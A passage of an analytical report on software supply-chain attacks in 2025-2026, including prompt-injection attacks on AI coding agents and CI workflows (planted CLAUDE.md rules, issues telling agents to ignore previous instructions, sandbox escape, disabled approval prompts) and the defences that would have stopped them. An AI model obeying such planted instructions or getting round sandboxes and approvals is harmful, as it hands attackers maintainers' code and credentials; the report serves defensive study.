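| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Hid a command in a branch name | Probably ran code, since a near-instant step took over two and a half minutes |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | Hid a command in a branch name | The command started but failed on an encoding error |
| Ambient Code's platform | Planted instructions for an AI reviewer | The reviewer refused |

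Sharma gives the number of successes as at least four, five and at least six in different places. All three figures are defensible. Build logs or the victims' own accounts confirm that the attacker's code ran in four repositories. It probably also ran in Microsoft's, which would make five, and RustPython would be the sixth if a command that failed halfway counts as a success. Hamsen and colleagues used GitHub's activity log and found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories. One of these was Datadog's main agent repository, where the attacks failed, so the success rate across all the targets was probably a little lower than it appears from Sharma's figures.

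Six of the seven attacks in the table did not involve an AI agent on the defending side. Robinson (2026), in the Open Source Security Foundation advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, blamed common misconfigurations. Projects had used `pull_request_target`, the trigger behind the Nx attack, to run strangers' code, had inserted strangers' text into shell commands (script injection), or had not checked who was starting a workflow. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that 38 percent of organisations had a workflow with a dangerous trigger or an opening for script injection.

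Trivy suffered the most damage. Nineteen minutes after the malicious build ran, the attacker used the stolen token to post a message on the project's front page, claiming to have revoked the token and made the project safe. But according to Sharma's summary of a disclosure by Aqua Security, Trivy's maker, someone also used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension to Open VSX. This was the version with prompts for victims' own AI tools. In a blog post about the takeover, Robert put the extension's exposure at about 34 hours.

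Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Three weeks later, attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to code that stole credentials. According to Nesbitt, the same actor did this using tokens from the first attack. Datadog Security Labs attributed it to TeamPCP, a group it listed separately from hackerbot-claw.

Datadog fared much better. Its vulnerable workflow could write to the repository, but company-wide rules prevented changes to the main branch and version tags, and the workflow had no critical secrets. Datadog Security Labs later wrote that these controls had stopped the attack from succeeding. Hamsen and colleagues wrote, more precisely, that the attacker had exploited the workflow but the controls had limited the damage.

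### The agents that refused

Hackerbot-claw planted instructions for two projects' AI agents, and both agents refused to follow them. At Ambient Code, the attacker replaced CLAUDE.md, the rule file that Claude Code reads, with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. A second pull request presented similar instructions as review guidelines. The project's AI reviewer, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified both as attacks and warned the maintainers not to merge them. Its second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

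At Datadog, the attacker targeted a Claude-based agent that assigned incoming issues to teams. The attacker opened one issue telling it to label every open issue and another telling it to add the attacker to the file that lists who must review changes. Claude pointed out the manipulation in both and continued assigning issues.

Ambient Code's agent could read pull requests and post comments but could not edit files or commit changes. If Claude had followed the attacker's instructions, it would have posted the false approval but could not have changed the front page. Sharma's claim that Claude's detection was the only defence that held undervalues these restrictions. They were especially important because the maintainers had let any GitHub user start the workflow, the same setting that exposed Cline.

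The attacker's texts were also easy to recognise. Both Datadog issues told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Khan's issue title for Cline looked like a routine fault and asked for something coding agents do every day, and Claude followed it every time. Khan's tests also used a different model, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The four refusals of clumsy prompts are weak evidence that the same agents would have resisted Khan's.

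### The AI companies' own workflows

Cline's maintainers had misconfigured Anthropic's component, but researchers kept finding similar weaknesses in agents that AI companies had built or configured themselves. In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* described an attack called Comment and Control, which the researcher Aonan Guan had confirmed worked against official GitHub tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

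Google's component for Gemini CLI had another vulnerability. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how researchers used a public issue to gain Editor access to a Google Cloud project, which gave them broad rights to change it. They combined planted instructions with a faulty restriction on the agent's tools and an exposed credentials file. In *GitLost*, Levi showed that a crafted issue in an organisation's public repository could make the agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows disclose data from the organisation's private repositories.

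In November 2026, nine months after the unauthorised Cline release, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a very similar route through OpenAI's Codex repository. The researchers started by planting an instruction for the agent that labelled issues, then used cache poisoning to work towards the Codex npm package. OpenAI's agent ran its commands in a sandbox, meant to isolate them from the rest of the build machine, so the researchers also had to escape it.

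## Which defences would have stopped these attacks, and where they have failed

Most of these attacks required several steps, so blocking any one step could have been enough to stop them. Nx is a useful example because its team described the safeguards it added after August 2025 and, nine months later, how an attacker got around them. Strumpflohner admitted that the team had made a critical mistake by letting anyone who got into the Nx repository also publish to npm. The team already reviewed every pull request but had no equivalent check on releases.

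### Approval before a build runs

Nx now requires a maintainer's approval before any automated build runs for an outside contributor. The rule covers every contribution because, if it covered only the first, an attacker could submit one harmless fix and then run later builds without approval.

Such a rule would have stopped the Amazon Q attack, which depended on CodeBuild running a stranger's pull request before anyone had read it. On its own, the rule would not have stopped the Nx attack, because `pull_request_target`, as Strumpflohner notes, bypasses the normal restrictions on outsiders' builds. GitHub advises projects not to use that trigger at all, though a project that follows the advice loses some convenience. In *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, Best (2026) describes giving up a system that automatically sorted outside contributions for the changelog of nuqs, his JavaScript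 library, because it relied on the trigger.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarises several other defaults that GitHub changed between March and July 2026. GitHub's standard component for fetching code no longer fetches outsiders' code under commonly exploited triggers unless a maintainer opts in. This would not have protected Nx, because the attacker put the command in the pull request's title and did not need the workflow to fetch the attacker's code. Builds with untrusted triggers can also no longer write to the shared cache. That should block the cache poisoning used against TanStack. It may also block the cache poisoning used against Cline, if GitHub counts a new issue as an untrusted trigger.

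Outside code can also enter a build through ready-made components. When attackers redirected the version labels on Trivy's GitHub component, a build that named an exact commit instead of a label would have kept running the old code. Kurmi (2026), in *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours*, reports that projects that named exact commits escaped a similar attack on two other components in May. The drawback is that somebody has to update the commit for each genuine new version.

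Approval takes up maintainers' time and delays contributors' test results. After the TanStack attack, Best stopped accepting outside pull requests while he checked his workflows. The approval rule also has to be exact. In CodeBreach, Wiz got past AWS's filters because they were loosely written.

### Limiting what a stolen token can do

Excess permissions helped the Amazon and Nx attackers, and later UNC6426. If CodeBuild's token had lacked permission to change code, the Amazon Q attacker could not have used it to commit anything. Nx's title-checking job needed only a read-only token, which the attacker could not have used to start the publishing workflow. Narrow permissions take little effort once they are in place, but someone first has to work out what each job needs.

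Short token lifetimes are less effective against a thief who acts quickly. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's guidance on these attacks, suggests limiting developers' access tokens to about seven days. After the Nx theft, attackers began exposing private repositories within about two days. If the leaked tokens had all been limited to seven days and their ages had been evenly spread, fewer than a third would have expired by then. In the Nx Console case, the intruder began using the stolen token almost at once and last used it just over five days later, according to Hsu.

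A project can also restrict where its builds send data. The Nx attacker made the publishing workflow send the npm token to a free web service, and a list of permitted addresses would have blocked that request. GitHub's network firewall for builds is in technical preview and so far only logs outgoing traffic. A list of permitted addresses would have helped less on developers' machines, because the Nx malware uploaded its data to GitHub, which developers can hardly block.

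### Publishing without stored tokens

Nx replaced its npm token with Trusted Publishing, which npm had made generally available in July 2025, a month before the attack. A maintainer specifies which repository and which workflow file may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so the project has no long-lived npm token for an attacker to steal.

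This would have prevented the unauthorised Cline release if Cline had also deleted its old token. It might not have protected Nx. The attacker would have had no token to use two days later, but had already run an altered version of Nx's publishing workflow. Code in that run could probably have requested a credential from npm directly. The malicious packages would then have carried genuine provenance, and the team would have lost its best clue that the packages came from outside.

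Attackers did something similar to TanStack in May 2026. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how they poisoned a cache through a pull request and waited for maintainers to merge unrelated changes. The release build then loaded the poisoned files, and the malware in the build obtained its own publishing credentials. It published every malicious version within six minutes without stealing an npm token.

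Maintainers who had otherwise given up stored tokens also had to keep one because, until 30 September 2026, Trusted Publishing did not cover the labels that mark a version as "latest" or "beta", according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). npm removed its oldest type of token in November 2025, but Aleinikov (2026) warns in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works* that the remaining type has an option that overrides a package's two-factor requirement. The Cline attacker published with a stored token three months after the removal.

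### The flaw in Trusted Publishing

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed that an attacker could publish some packages through Trusted Publishing without breaking into anything. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified the approved repository by its owner and name, although GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, the old name could become available. Anyone who registered that name and added a workflow file with the expected filename could publish the package.

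The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw applied only if nobody had yet published the package from the approved repository. npm recorded the permanent number at the first publication, so the exposed packages were those whose maintainers had set up the feature but never used it from that repository.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 such packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were small. The researchers carried out the whole attack on their own package, and the resulting release had valid provenance. They did not know whether anyone else had exploited the flaw.

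Bloom reported it on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October. Bloom says its last six messages went unanswered. A new Trusted Publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it successfully, so maintainers have to set it up shortly before a release. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had tied older, already used configurations to permanent numbers. If The Hacker News is right about how npm worked before the fix, npm had already done so when each configuration was first used to publish.

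### Why valid provenance did not mean a clean package

The malicious Nx versions published in 2025 could be identified by their missing provenance, but npm did not block them because it provided provenance only as information and did not require it for installation. Nx and Nx Console now check the provenance of the latest Nx version before running it. This check would catch a repeat of the 2025 attack because the attacker published from outside the project's build.

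It would not have caught the worm of 28 August 2026, which started in `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, a JavaScript package with 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that a comment on a pull request could start the package's release workflow, which did not check who had written the comment. The workflow then installed the attacker's code while it had permission to publish. The attacker used that permission to release ten malicious versions under the package's real name.

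All the provenance evidence was genuine, but it showed that the job had run in that repository, "not that the job was clean", according to JFrog's *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the malware stole cloud credentials and could republish itself on npm and on the Ruby and Python registries.

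GitHub closed this route in October. npm now rejects publishing credentials from builds started by a comment, as it already did for builds started by `pull_request_target`. An attacker who can get malicious code into an ordinary release can still easily get around the restriction. In July 2026 an attacker stole the access token of an automation account belonging to AsyncAPI, an open-source project, and pushed changes to branches that publish automatically. Microsoft (2026) found that the project's normal release workflows then built and published the poisoned packages, again with valid provenance. The TanStack attack also used a normal publishing build, which followed a maintainer's merge.

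Some developers want package authors to sign releases with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. InfoQ reports their complaint that npm has refused to add this for a decade, and one developer's reply that a compromised build system will sign compromised packages too. That is true if the key is stored in the build system. A key kept on the author's own machine would have stopped the TanStack attack and the August worm, but the author would then have to take part in every release, which is also the main drawback of requiring a person to confirm each one.

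### A person confirms the release

Nx began requiring a maintainer to confirm each release of its npm packages with a second authentication factor. Such a check would probably have stopped the 2025 attack, the TanStack attack and the August worm, because in each case the maintainers would have received a request to approve a release they had not planned.

npm has offered its own version, called staged publishing, since May 2026. The build uploads the package to a waiting area and npm emails the maintainer, who can inspect the package before approving or rejecting it. Both decisions require two-factor authentication, and the build cannot supply it. An attacker who controls the build still needs the maintainer's second factor.

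Best adopted this for nuqs, which has over three million weekly downloads. Before he approves a release, he rebuilds the package from source on his own machine and checks that the result exactly matches the package awaiting approval. A mismatch would reveal tampering inside GitHub's build. But the comparison cannot detect malicious code that is already in the source, so it would not have caught the Amazon or AsyncAPI attacks, where both copies would have contained the attacker's changes.

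The work is considerable for a volunteer. Best had to split a largely automatic process into three phases, with manual steps between them. A project that publishes dozens of packages at once would have more to inspect, and maintainers might start to approve releases out of habit. Staged publishing and Trusted Publishing are both optional, so the projects with the least time for security may be the last to adopt them.

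Nx's approval rule did not cover its Nx Console extension, which Hsu calls an oversight. According to Kurmi, a malicious version of the extension released in May 2026 infected a GitHub employee's computer, and the attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. Nx now requires a second person to approve each Nx Console release.

Confirming a release does not stop an attacker who acts after publication. Even if Anthropic had carefully approved every release of its Claude Code extension, the attacker who swapped the copies in Cursor's marketplace cache would still have succeeded.

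### Turning off install scripts

The Nx malware, the unauthorised Cline release and the Shai-Hulud worms all first ran on victims' machines through install scripts. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm's command-line tool runs install scripts from a project's dependencies only if the project has approved them. The approvals are saved in a file that developers share with the rest of the project, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains.

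The new default also stops npm from automatically compiling a package's code on the user's machine. Some packages include a build file for this purpose, and npm used to start the compilation even when the package had no install script. Sharma (2026) found in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that eight of the August worm's ten versions used a malicious build file of this type. npm 12 would have blocked it, but many of the package's users may still have had an older version.

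Legitimate packages with compiled parts need this step, so the change breaks some builds until a developer approves the exceptions. Best points out that an attacker could later take over an approved package. A coding agent with permission to edit the project's files can also edit the list of approvals.

The npm setting only blocks code that runs while a package is being installed. The AsyncAPI malware ran when a program loaded the package, and Microsoft's account mentions no need for an install script. Editor extensions such as Amazon Q and Nx Console run their code when the editor loads them, so the setting does not affect them either.

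### Waiting before installing a new version

Developers can also tell their package manager, the program that downloads packages, to ignore versions younger than a chosen age. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours. The delay is meant to give someone time to find a malicious version and have it removed.

The detection times support this for popular packages. The malicious Nx packages and the unauthorised Cline release were each available for less than twelve hours. Outside researchers noticed the malicious TanStack packages within roughly 20 minutes. In March 2026, the malicious versions of axios, a library with over 100 million weekly downloads, were gone from npm in under three hours. A one-day delay would have been enough in every case.

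Delaying the installation of new releases gives researchers and automated scanners time to examine a package, but they may not find malware before the delay ends. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests. AWS did not publicly warn about the compromised Amazon Q extension until six days after its release, so a three-day delay might have ended too early.

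The Nx Console compromise began in an outside project that the Nx contributor was working on. The project's settings included a seven-day waiting period, which should have blocked the malicious TanStack package. But the project specified version 10.14 of pnpm, an alternative to npm's own tool, and pnpm supports the waiting period only from version 10.16. The older version ignored the setting without a warning. Hsu considers this the most important gap behind the theft of the contributor's credentials, and advises projects to make builds fail if pnpm is too old.

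A delay also holds back urgent repairs. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026 but proposes security updates immediately. A general age limit in a package manager may not exempt security updates, and Best complains that his age limit delays fixes for serious vulnerabilities. Developers who wait still have to act on warnings. Aleinikov notes that npm's audit command can report a malicious version only after somebody has found it and published an advisory.

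### Keeping secrets out of plain files

The Nx and TanStack malware both stole tokens that GitHub's command-line tool had left accessible to other programs. Hsu recommends keeping the token in a password manager that supplies it only when the developer runs a GitHub command. This would have protected the most valuable thing the Nx malware stole from many of its victims.

Nx already had that practice in May 2026, but did not check whether contributors followed it, and the compromised contributor's machine was not set up that way. The company has since banned direct use of GitHub's tool on developers' machines. Password managers still carry a smaller risk, because the malicious Nx Console version also collected the contents of 1Password's command-line session if the user had left one open.

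A password manager does not protect a secret that a coding agent sees after the manager releases it, because the secret can end up in session records like those stolen from Cursor's supplier.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts for coding agents

A sandbox limits the files an agent can change and the addresses it can contact, regardless of the model's output. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the current project would have kept the instruction file aimed at Codex from altering the agent's computer-wide settings. If it had also restricted reading to the project, it would have stopped an agent from following a planted instruction to read SSH keys elsewhere on the disk.

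It would have done little to stop most of the Nx theft or the tampered Claude Code extension, because in both cases the malware ran as ordinary code outside any agent.

Sandboxes restrict useful work too. An agent often needs the network to install packages and may need files outside the project, and an attacker can exploit every exception. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as researchers showed when they escaped from the one around OpenAI's issue-labelling agent.

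The AI tools that the Nx malware used showed approval prompts by default, but the malware could turn them off. Codex treated a user's past work in a folder as consent to trust everything in it, including instruction files added later.

Asking developers for approval more often is only a partial defence, because people who see many similar requests may approve them without reading. Neither the investigators of these attacks nor the AIShellJack researchers measured how often this happens. Zorz reports Bloom's finding, based on data from dozens of organisations, that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. Approving each one would mean about 16 decisions every working day, not counting the packages' dependencies or the agent's other commands.

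Users are more likely to pay attention to a request if it is rare and concerns something they did not expect. The Nx maintainer who spotted the malicious Nx Console release was reacting to a single routine email about a release nobody had planned. Coding agents could likewise ask users to approve their settings again only when a tool server or another program they start has changed. The request would have to show what had changed, since approving only a server's name would let an attacker replace the program behind it, much as npm's trust in a repository's name let a new owner publish.

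Asking users to approve each new server would have given victims a chance to notice the one that the SANDWORM_MODE packages added to their assistants, and the one in the Codex instruction file. This defence works only if the agent cannot answer the question itself or edit the record of past approvals. Malware with the user's full permissions could still do both unless the record is stored somewhere it cannot write.

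### The attacks against the main defences

In the table, "yes" means the defence, correctly set up, would have blocked the attack as it happened. For the delay column, we assume the delay also applies to editor extensions. "Privileged builds" are builds that can publish, change code or access secrets.

| Attack | Outsiders cannot start privileged builds | No stored publishing token | A second person confirms the release | Install scripts off | One-day delay |
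|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | Yes | No | Probably | No | Unclear |
| August 2026 worm | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
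| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |

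## Whether these were failures of AI or of ordinary pipeline security

Those five defences would work just as well in a project that had never used a coding assistant, which is one reason some security researchers regard these attacks as old failures that happened to hit AI tools. Others argue that coding agents have created a kind of weakness that the old defences don't remove. Better build settings and narrower tokens are enough if the causes were old, but if agents are a new kind of risk, their makers also have to redesign the tools.

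### The argument that the causes were old

The main evidence for this view is *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, in which Valsorda examines how attackers first got in. He included every case he could find from 2024 and 2025, except packages that were malicious from the start, flaws in package managers, and attacks on applications that no other software depends on.

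Of the 18 cases, phishing accounts for five and triggers such as `pull_request_target` for another five. Two others began with a leaked long-lived credential, and he suspected the same of three more. In the remaining three, the attacker took control of something its owner had handed over, sold or let lapse. The best known of these is XZ Utils, a compression library whose maintainer gave an attacker access after a long pressure campaign.

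AI is not among these causes. In all five trigger cases, the attacker then stole a long-lived credential, as happened at Nx. The Amazon Q attack, which Valsorda did not include, followed much the same course on a different build service.

The weaknesses are also common. Datadog Security Labs found a vulnerable workflow in 38 percent of organisations, and counting weaknesses in ready-made components raises the share to two in three. It also found that 71 percent never tied any component to an exact commit. GitHub had explained the danger of `pull_request_target` more than four years before the Nx attack.

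The 38 percent figure means that attackers had plenty of openings that involved no AI. It doesn't estimate how many organisations an attacker could seriously harm, because a vulnerable workflow may hold nothing worth stealing. Datadog also sells a scanner for these faults, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly reported in May 2026 that attackers were using "traditional supply chain tactics" against the libraries and connectors around leading AI models. It had seen no breakthrough in defeating the security of the models themselves.

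Valsorda's survey provides less evidence against a new kind of weakness than it seems to. It excludes editor extensions such as Amazon Q because other software does not depend on them. It looks only at how attackers got in, so it does not count the Nx malware's use of AI tools after it reached a machine. The period it covers also ended before the Cline release and hackerbot-claw.

### The argument that agents create a new kind of weakness

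Security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and similar tools in 2025 and named them IDEsaster. He argued to The Hacker News that companies that add an agent to an editor treat the editor's existing features as safe "because they've been there for years". For example, a settings file can name the program that the editor uses to check code. This was reasonable while only the developer changed the settings. Once an agent can change them too, text planted in a project can cause the agent to name the attacker's program, which the editor then runs.

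Marzouk found attack routes that worked in every AI code editor he tested, which suggests a shared assumption more than separate mistakes. His remedy, "Secure for AI", is for designers to consider how someone could abuse a product's AI components over time. He saw the same problem in PromptPwnd, where the existing application was GitHub Actions.

Gemini CLI's workflow is the best evidence for his view. Google had applied the standard remedy for the flaw that exposed Nx, but Aikido's planted text still worked because the model read it. A maintainer who followed the standard advice on injection could therefore still be vulnerable.

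Agents can also bring in malicious code without any planted instructions. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers a package name that an AI assistant made up, then waits for the assistant to recommend it again. AWS gives no count of victims. Vanderlee and Carrera mention a reported case in which North Korean attackers uploaded malicious cryptocurrency-themed packages, and a coding agent co-wrote the change that added one to a legitimate trading project. A human developer could have picked the same package, so this case is weaker evidence of a new kind of vulnerability than the Gemini CLI case.

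### Which cases support which view

The most damaging attacks support the view that these were failures of ordinary pipeline security. The Nx, TanStack and AsyncAPI attackers and the people who wrote the worms could have done the same to projects with no connection to AI. In the Amazon Q and Nx cases, the attackers used AI only after they had compromised the software. The Amazon Q attacker used it to try to delete files, which failed, and the Nx attackers used it to search for files, which found little.

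The swapped Claude Code extension is a slightly different case. Leaving passwords in stored records is an old mistake, but these were records of coding-agent sessions, which companies now keep in large numbers.

PromptPwnd, the instruction file aimed at Codex and the flaws that Marzouk found in AI code editors support his view. In these cases attackers could get in through the agent, and securing build triggers would not have protected a developer who opened a malicious folder. But researchers found most of these weaknesses before they caused any known harm, so they are more evidence of what could happen than of what has happened.

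The Cline compromise can be seen as a failure of both AI and ordinary pipeline security. If the attacker came in through the issue-sorting agent, as seems likely, the attack would not have happened without it. The attacker also needed a build cache that the agent's workflow shared with a publishing workflow, and a token that Cline thought it had deleted. Separating the caches or deleting the token would have prevented the attacker's release, even if Claude had followed any instructions in the issue titles it read.

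In the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker claimed to be an AI and mostly exploited ordinary mistakes, while the defenders' agents refused to cooperate. An automated attacker can try more repositories than a person can, which is a reason to fix such mistakes faster.

The two views are therefore less opposed than they sound, because agents give attackers a new way in, but the damage still depends on tokens and permissions. Since nobody can yet filter planted instructions reliably, the main defense is still to give the agent little access. This works well for an agent that labels issues. Marzouk's argument is strongest on a developer's own machine, where limiting access works less well because an agent is useful there for reading files, running commands and installing packages.

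### Theft, destruction and hidden changes

Sorting the attacks by what the attackers wanted shows a clear difference in how often they succeeded.

| Aim | Cases | What attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing secrets | Nx, the Shai-Hulud worms, Trivy, TanStack | Thousands of working credentials, and further break-ins that used them |
| Destroying data | Amazon Q, UNC6426, the Trivy takeover | No known loss from Amazon Q; UNC6426 destroyed one company's production systems; someone deleted years of Trivy releases |
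| Changing a product unnoticed | Amazon Q, the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | Both changes reached users, but for only about 31 hours and 11 hours |

Theft suits an attacker who expects to be caught quickly. The main malicious Nx packages were gone from npm within about four hours, but most of the GitHub tokens they had stolen still worked three days later. A hidden change, by contrast, is valuable only until someone finds it. Where attackers destroyed things, they did it themselves with stolen access, not through an AI agent that followed a planted prompt.

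This sorting is biased because the table cannot include hidden changes that nobody has found. Such changes can last for months in software other than AI tools. Vanderlee and Carrera describe attackers who controlled the hosting of updates for the text editor Notepad++ from June to December 2025. Vanderlee and Carrera consider tampering with a vendor's own code or updates still rare, and say most of the cases they know of were espionage against a few chosen targets.

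A compromise of a small npm package called typo-crypto went undetected for longer. In March 2025 an attacker added a file to it that looked like part of a well-known library and did nothing until it received one particular kind of input. AWS researchers found the file only while investigating the axios attack of March 2026. Few people had downloaded the package, which helps to explain why nobody noticed and why the attacker gained so little.

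### What a hidden change would need beyond access

Several of the attackers had enough access to change a product. The Amazon Q attacker could write to the repository, the Nx attacker could publish any version, and UNC6426 had full administrator rights in its victim's cloud. None of this access would have been enough to keep a change in place for months.

The attacker would also have to understand the product well enough to alter it without breaking anything. The TanStack malware accidentally broke the project's tests. The Amazon Q attacker did better by studying the build scripts and keeping the malicious code out of test builds, but used that code to order a deletion that users would have noticed at once if it had worked.

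A hidden change also has to get past code reviewers, either by looking harmless or by being added after they have finished. Valsorda notes that the XZ backdoor was in a release file that did not match the public source. A change in the source has to survive later edits by developers who do not know it is there, and a change made during the build has to be repeated for every release.

Finally, the attacker has to be selective, as in the quiet attacks that Vanderlee and Carrera describe, because malware that contacts a strange server from thousands of machines soon attracts attention. The attackers who tampered with installers for DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program, first collected information about each machine and sent their more powerful malware only to targets of interest. In the most costly case, North Korean attackers stole about $1.4 billion. They tricked their way onto a developer's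 computer at a cryptocurrency company and changed the company's software so that it altered one customer's transactions.

Some of these attacks are getting easier to carry out. AWS reports that attackers now split malicious code among several packages that look harmless separately, or maintain a useful package for months before turning it against its users. Others publish a clean package that later downloads its harmful part from elsewhere. Generative AI can supply well-written code, documentation and invented maintainers for these packages. AWS doesn't measure how common any of this is, and AI does not obviously shorten the months some attackers spend maintaining a package before they use it.

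### Who is behind the attacks

Most of the attackers that investigators have named want money, including the best-known state-linked group. On 29 July 2026, AWS attributed the attacks on typo-crypto, axios, and the popular npm packages debug and chalk (September 2025) to a single North Korean group, known as BlueNoroff or Sapphire Sleet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for Axios and Other npm Supply Chain*.

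AWS has medium confidence in this attribution, based on similar methods, reused code and the servers that the malware contacted. Google also attributes the axios attack to North Korea, but Vanderlee and Carrera do not link it to the other three. In the debug, chalk and axios cases, the group got in by deceiving a maintainer, and no AI tool was involved in that step. Valsorda lists the debug and chalk attack under phishing, and the email asked the maintainer to update his two-factor authentication.

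The other main attacker is TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780. From February to May 2026 it used stolen credentials to move from one victim to the next. *Checkmarx Attack Chain*, by the security researcher Rami McCarthy (2026), traces how secrets stolen through Trivy in March gave the group access to Checkmarx, a security company that used Trivy in its builds. Checkmarx replaced only some of its credentials, and the group used the rest to poison the company's software again in April and in May, 47 days after the first time. The April attack reached Bitwarden, whose automated update tool fetched the poisoned software and leaked a token for publishing Bitwarden's command-line program.

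TeamPCP also used Trivy to get the publishing token for LiteLLM, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold keys for several AI services. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported that the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* puts the library's downloads at nearly 95 million a month. At that average rate, there would be almost 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but many would have been of older, clean versions.

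*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) covers a warning Google issued in September 2026 and describes two of the methods Google reported for the group UNC6780. The group's malware reads tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines, much as the Amazon Q attacker did with CodeBuild. It also hides files in the project folders that AI assistants use, where developers are unlikely to look. The group then collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

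Google thinks AI assistants have made this easier by speeding up development, which probably leads developers to examine outside packages less carefully. That is plausible, but Coker's article includes no measurements of it. If Google is right, AI contributes to the problem in a way that neither the causes Valsorda gives nor the flaws Marzouk describes would cover.

### Companies that build AI

AI companies use the same open-source packages as everyone else and have been hit by the same attacks. On 31 March 2026, an automated build that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version of axios. The build had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that ChatGPT, Codex and other programs come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes from the order of events in the build that the attacker probably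 did not obtain the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow, which used a movable version label for a component and had no waiting period for new packages.

Six weeks later the TanStack malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers. Paganini (2026) attributes that wave of attacks to TeamPCP in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*. The malware took a limited number of credentials from internal repositories, which also contained signing certificates for several operating systems. OpenAI had been introducing a waiting period since the axios incident, but it had not yet reached those two computers, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that anyone had altered its software or misused the credentials.

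Both incidents closely fit the view that these compromises had old causes. They also show that an attacker who gains access can still face large obstacles to sabotage. A thief with OpenAI's certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT application look genuine, but would still have had to get people to install it. OpenAI also arranged for Apple to refuse approval to new programs signed with the old certificate, so Macs would have blocked them by default.

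Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach connected to LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The criminal group Lapsus$ offered for sale what it said were four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with the company, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the stolen material might include details of how AI companies train their models. Mercor had not confirmed how much the attackers took.

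Halborn's *Explained* (2026), a security company's account of the Mercor breach, suggests that knowing how a company collects its training data could help someone poison it. No known attack on these companies has achieved this kind of sabotage. The documented losses are credentials and data, and certificates may also have been exposed.

An AI company's coding tools would be an attractive place to hide a malicious change, because the company can also use them to build its next models. Anthropic says that Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), an article from the news outlet Axios. People still choose the research goals, but they can do so without reading the code written to reach them. The less of that code people read, the more likely a compromised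 coding agent's changes would go unnoticed.
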